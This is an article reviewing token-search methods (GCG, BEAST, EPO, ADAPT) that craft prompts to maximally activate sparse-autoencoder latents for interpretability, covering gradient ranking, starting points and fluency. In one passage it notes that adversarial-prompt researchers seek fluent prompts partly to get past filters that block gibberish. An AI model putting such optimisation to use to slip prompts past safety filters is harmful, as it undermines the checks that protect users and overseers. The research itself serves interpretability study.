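ADAPT's average ratio was higher than or about equal to every other method's in all six layers, and its lead over GCG is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻²⁸). GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different latents, which may explain why a combination does well. Cardoso and colleagues don't report results for ADAPT with one component removed, so the individual contributions of the beam search, the mixture of swaps and the separate groups are unknown.

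BEAST's result also limits how much of GCG's performance can be attributed to the gradient, because BEAST uses no gradient and still did better than GCG on more than 40% of the latents. But the two methods also differ in their number of candidates, their source of tokens and how they build a prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. Comparing GCG with a version that draws replacement tokens at random would isolate it.

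EPO ranked low partly because of how the test was designed. GCG made six independent attempts at each latent and only the best counted, whereas EPO's six candidates soon become versions of a single prompt at different levels of fluency. The scores ignored fluency, so the part of EPO's search that went into readable text did not count. ADAPT also had an advantage over EPO because its three groups of candidates never mix.

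These differences help explain why GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents here and lost to it on 92% in ContextBench, where the score was the highest activation at any token and only fluent texts counted. The problem is common in text optimisation research. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) notes that nearly every new optimiser comes with its own models, settings and objective, so its reported gains are hard to attribute. Small changes can matter a lot. GCG, for example, was only a slight modification of AutoPrompt. The TROPT software lets researchers change only the optimiser while the model and target stay fixed, and it includes relaxations as well as token searches. Neither benchmark tested a relaxation on its latents, so their results don't show that relaxation would have failed there.

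### How well the gradient ranks the candidates

Cardoso and colleagues also tested the swap estimate directly. For 50 latents from all six layers, they took the most and the least successful of GCG's six runs and returned to the prompts each run had visited. For these prompts they generated new swaps, 64 from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and 64 from the model's own predictions, and measured which swaps raised the activation.

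Among the swaps that GCG proposed, a token near the bottom of the 1,024 ranks was nearly as likely to help as one near the top. Improvements from the top ranks tended to be larger, though, so those ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

The estimate can separate promising tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, although it can hardly rank the promising ones. Improvements were spread evenly among the 1,024 tokens, but these are only about 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those with better estimates.

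Improvements that the model itself proposed were also more common at the top of the gradient's ranking. But a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, raised the activation despite ranking at the very bottom of the vocabulary. A search that uses only the gradient's shortlist would never try these tokens, which is a good reason to include proposals from another source, as ADAPT does.

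### Why a noisy estimate is still useful

A weak correlation over a whole vocabulary almost disappears within a shortlist of the tokens with the best estimates. Suppose the estimates and the true gains for 256,128 tokens both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.2. The 1,024 best estimates then average 2.96 standard deviations above the mean, so the true gains of those tokens average 0.2 × 2.96 = 0.59 standard deviations above their own mean, which is clearly better than a random selection. But the estimates within the shortlist differ little from one another, so their correlation with the true gains falls to about 0.06.

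In this invented example, swaps at least one standard deviation better than average are only 1.2 times as common in the top tenth of the shortlist as in the bottom tenth. Swaps at least four standard deviations better are about twice as common in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth, and about eight times as common in the shortlist as in the whole vocabulary. The experiment showed the same pattern, in which improvements counted regardless of size look evenly spread through the shortlist, but the largest ones cluster at the top.

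Token search can use such a weak signal because it tests its candidates. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 shortlisted swaps brings a large gain, compared with 1 in 10,000 across the whole vocabulary. A search that tests 32 candidates in each of 50 iterations then has about an 80% chance of trying at least one such swap if it draws from the shortlist, and about a 15% chance if it draws from the whole vocabulary.

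### When the best estimates are steps too far

Swapping in the tokens with the highest estimates sometimes doesn't help. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) needed pairs of tokens whose internal representations had a chosen degree of similarity, so they fixed one token and used a version of GCG to find the other. This worked for the models' last layer. In earlier layers, the tokens with the most favourable gradients did not reliably reduce the error, and the researchers suspected that such swaps amount to steps that are too long.

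They therefore adapted backtracking line search, a standard method for controlling the size of a gradient step. The program considers only tokens whose gradients are below a bound, so it skips the tokens that ordinary GCG would rank highest. If a swap doesn't reduce the error enough, the program rejects it and cuts the bound to a fifth of its value. With this change, the researchers found all the pairs they needed for similarities from 0.1 to 0.8, but not for higher ones.

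This fits the earlier bound on the estimate's error, since a token with a very high estimate is often far away. But a modest estimate doesn't guarantee a short distance, because a distant token can lie almost at right angles to the gradient. The target here was also a middle value that a large change could overshoot, whereas in dreaming a larger activation is always better. Kolling and colleagues don't report how often the search succeeded without the bound, so it's unclear how much the bound helped.

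The estimate doesn't consistently get worse with depth. Kolling and colleagues had trouble in the earlier layers, whereas GCG's results on SAE latents were weaker in the later ones. The target and the algorithm differed, and either difference could explain the opposite patterns.

### Starting points and paths

Even with a useful shortlist, GCG's result depends on chance. Cardoso and colleagues selected 50 latents from the last three of their six layers, oversampling those on which GCG had made slow progress. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, one written by the model and the other made of random tokens. Runs from the same prompt differed only in which positions and tokens GCG randomly sampled. For a given latent and starting prompt, the median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.20 of the latent's highest activation on the dataset. If that highest activation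 were 50, the best and worst of the three runs would typically differ by about 10.

The model-written start led to a higher activation than the random one in 62% of comparisons. They had been the best and worst of the six starting prompts in the main benchmark. The test used only one prompt of each type, so it can't show that model-written starts are better in general. The starting point affected the outcome, but much still depended on the path the search took, so several independent searches are more useful than one long one.

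A search can get stuck even when there are few prompts to choose from. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences of two symbols and looked for prompts that would make the model continue in a chosen way. There are only 64 prompts of length six, so they could rank them all. On one of their two models, for targets that specified how likely each continuation should be, GCG's prompts ranked between 5th and 16th on average.

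Baker and colleagues' own method adjusts the probabilities of a random process that generates prompts, using a gradient computed from samples of the model's output. It then converts the result into a single prompt. The method usually ranked in the top three for the same targets, so a continuous search followed by a conversion can beat GCG. But on a task with balanced brackets and 50 symbols, GCG scored 0.61 and the new method only about 0.02. The method also assumes that the model's predictions follow a simple statistical form, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge is at best a loose approximation for real language models.

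### Whether dreams need to be fluent

Thompson and colleagues designed EPO to favor fluent prompts because the prompts with the highest activations can be unreadable or unrelated to what a neuron normally does. Graham and colleagues add that fluent texts are more likely to occur in practice, harder to detect as artificial, and more informative about a model's mechanisms. Cardoso and colleagues question whether dreaming needs fluency at all. Researchers who study adversarial prompts want fluency partly to get past filters that block gibberish, but researchers studying a latent face no such filter.

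Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty could help the search reach higher activations by steering it away from gibberish, which may contain many poor local maxima. They added the penalty to GCG on the 50 harder latents, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger weights lowered the activations across the whole set. The penalty was constant throughout each run, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from ADAPT's late penalty.

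The other possible benefit is that the prompts are easier for people to understand. Three raters, one of whom co-wrote the preprint, judged prompts for 60 latents: the 50 harder ones and ten more on which dreaming had beaten the dataset examples. For each latent, they saw an explanation of what it detects, its strongest dataset examples, and three prompts in random order. The prompts came from GCG, GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT. A rating of 1 meant no discernible pattern, 3 a pattern that made sense only with the explanation, and 5 an obvious pattern that matched the examples. The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

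The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, ratings rose with activation (r = 0.645), but activation accounted for less than half of the variation in ratings, and the relationship was less clear at low activations. Most of the GCG prompts that beat the dataset examples were easy to interpret despite being gibberish. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's, probably because their activations were higher. But ADAPT also uses a fluency penalty and takes many of its tokens from the model's predictions, so its ratings don't prove that fluency is irrelevant.

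The raters also had an easier task than a researcher who doesn't yet know what a latent does. Someone who has just read that a latent detects magnets can spot "magnetism" in a string of fragments. Without that explanation, the other fragments would seem equally plausible as clues, and fluency might matter more. A fair test would have people guess the latent's function from the prompts alone. Three raters and ten-token prompts from one model with about 2 billion parameters are also a narrow basis for a general rule.

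Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, help explain why gibberish can be informative. They used GCG to find strings that make a model continue as it would after an ordinary sentence, then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In a model trained on children's stories, one 19-word string ended with "dancers" and a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the predictions by 16.2 on their scale, while removing the next most influential word, "Bee", changed them by only 2.8. Most tokens had little effect. If dreams are similar, a person who recognises the few tokens that matter can ignore the rest.

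The most influential tokens in the optimised strings were often punctuation, which the swap estimate tended to undervalue in the experiment on SAE latents. Ordinary sentences also depended heavily on punctuation and nouns. But the optimised strings used more tokens that were rare in the training data, and simple classifiers could distinguish them from natural text using just a few of the model's activations. So the model made similar predictions from clearly different internal states. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar difference in an image classifier, whose early and middle layers respond differently to dreamed images and photographs.

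That finding supports the case for fluency, because prompts that put the model in an unusual state may not show how a latent behaves on normal text. It is only indirectly relevant to dreaming, since Melamed and colleagues optimised their prompts to reproduce a model's output, not to activate a latent. When they switched off the most distinctive activations, the optimised prompts usually lost no more effectiveness than the natural ones, so the unusual activations may not be what makes the optimised prompts work.

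How much fluency matters also depends on what the dream is for. An auditor who wants to know which realistic texts will set off a behaviour needs fluent prompts, even if they produce lower activation. The ratings suggest that a researcher trying to identify the concept behind a latent should look for high activation first and add a fluency penalty late in the search, if at all.
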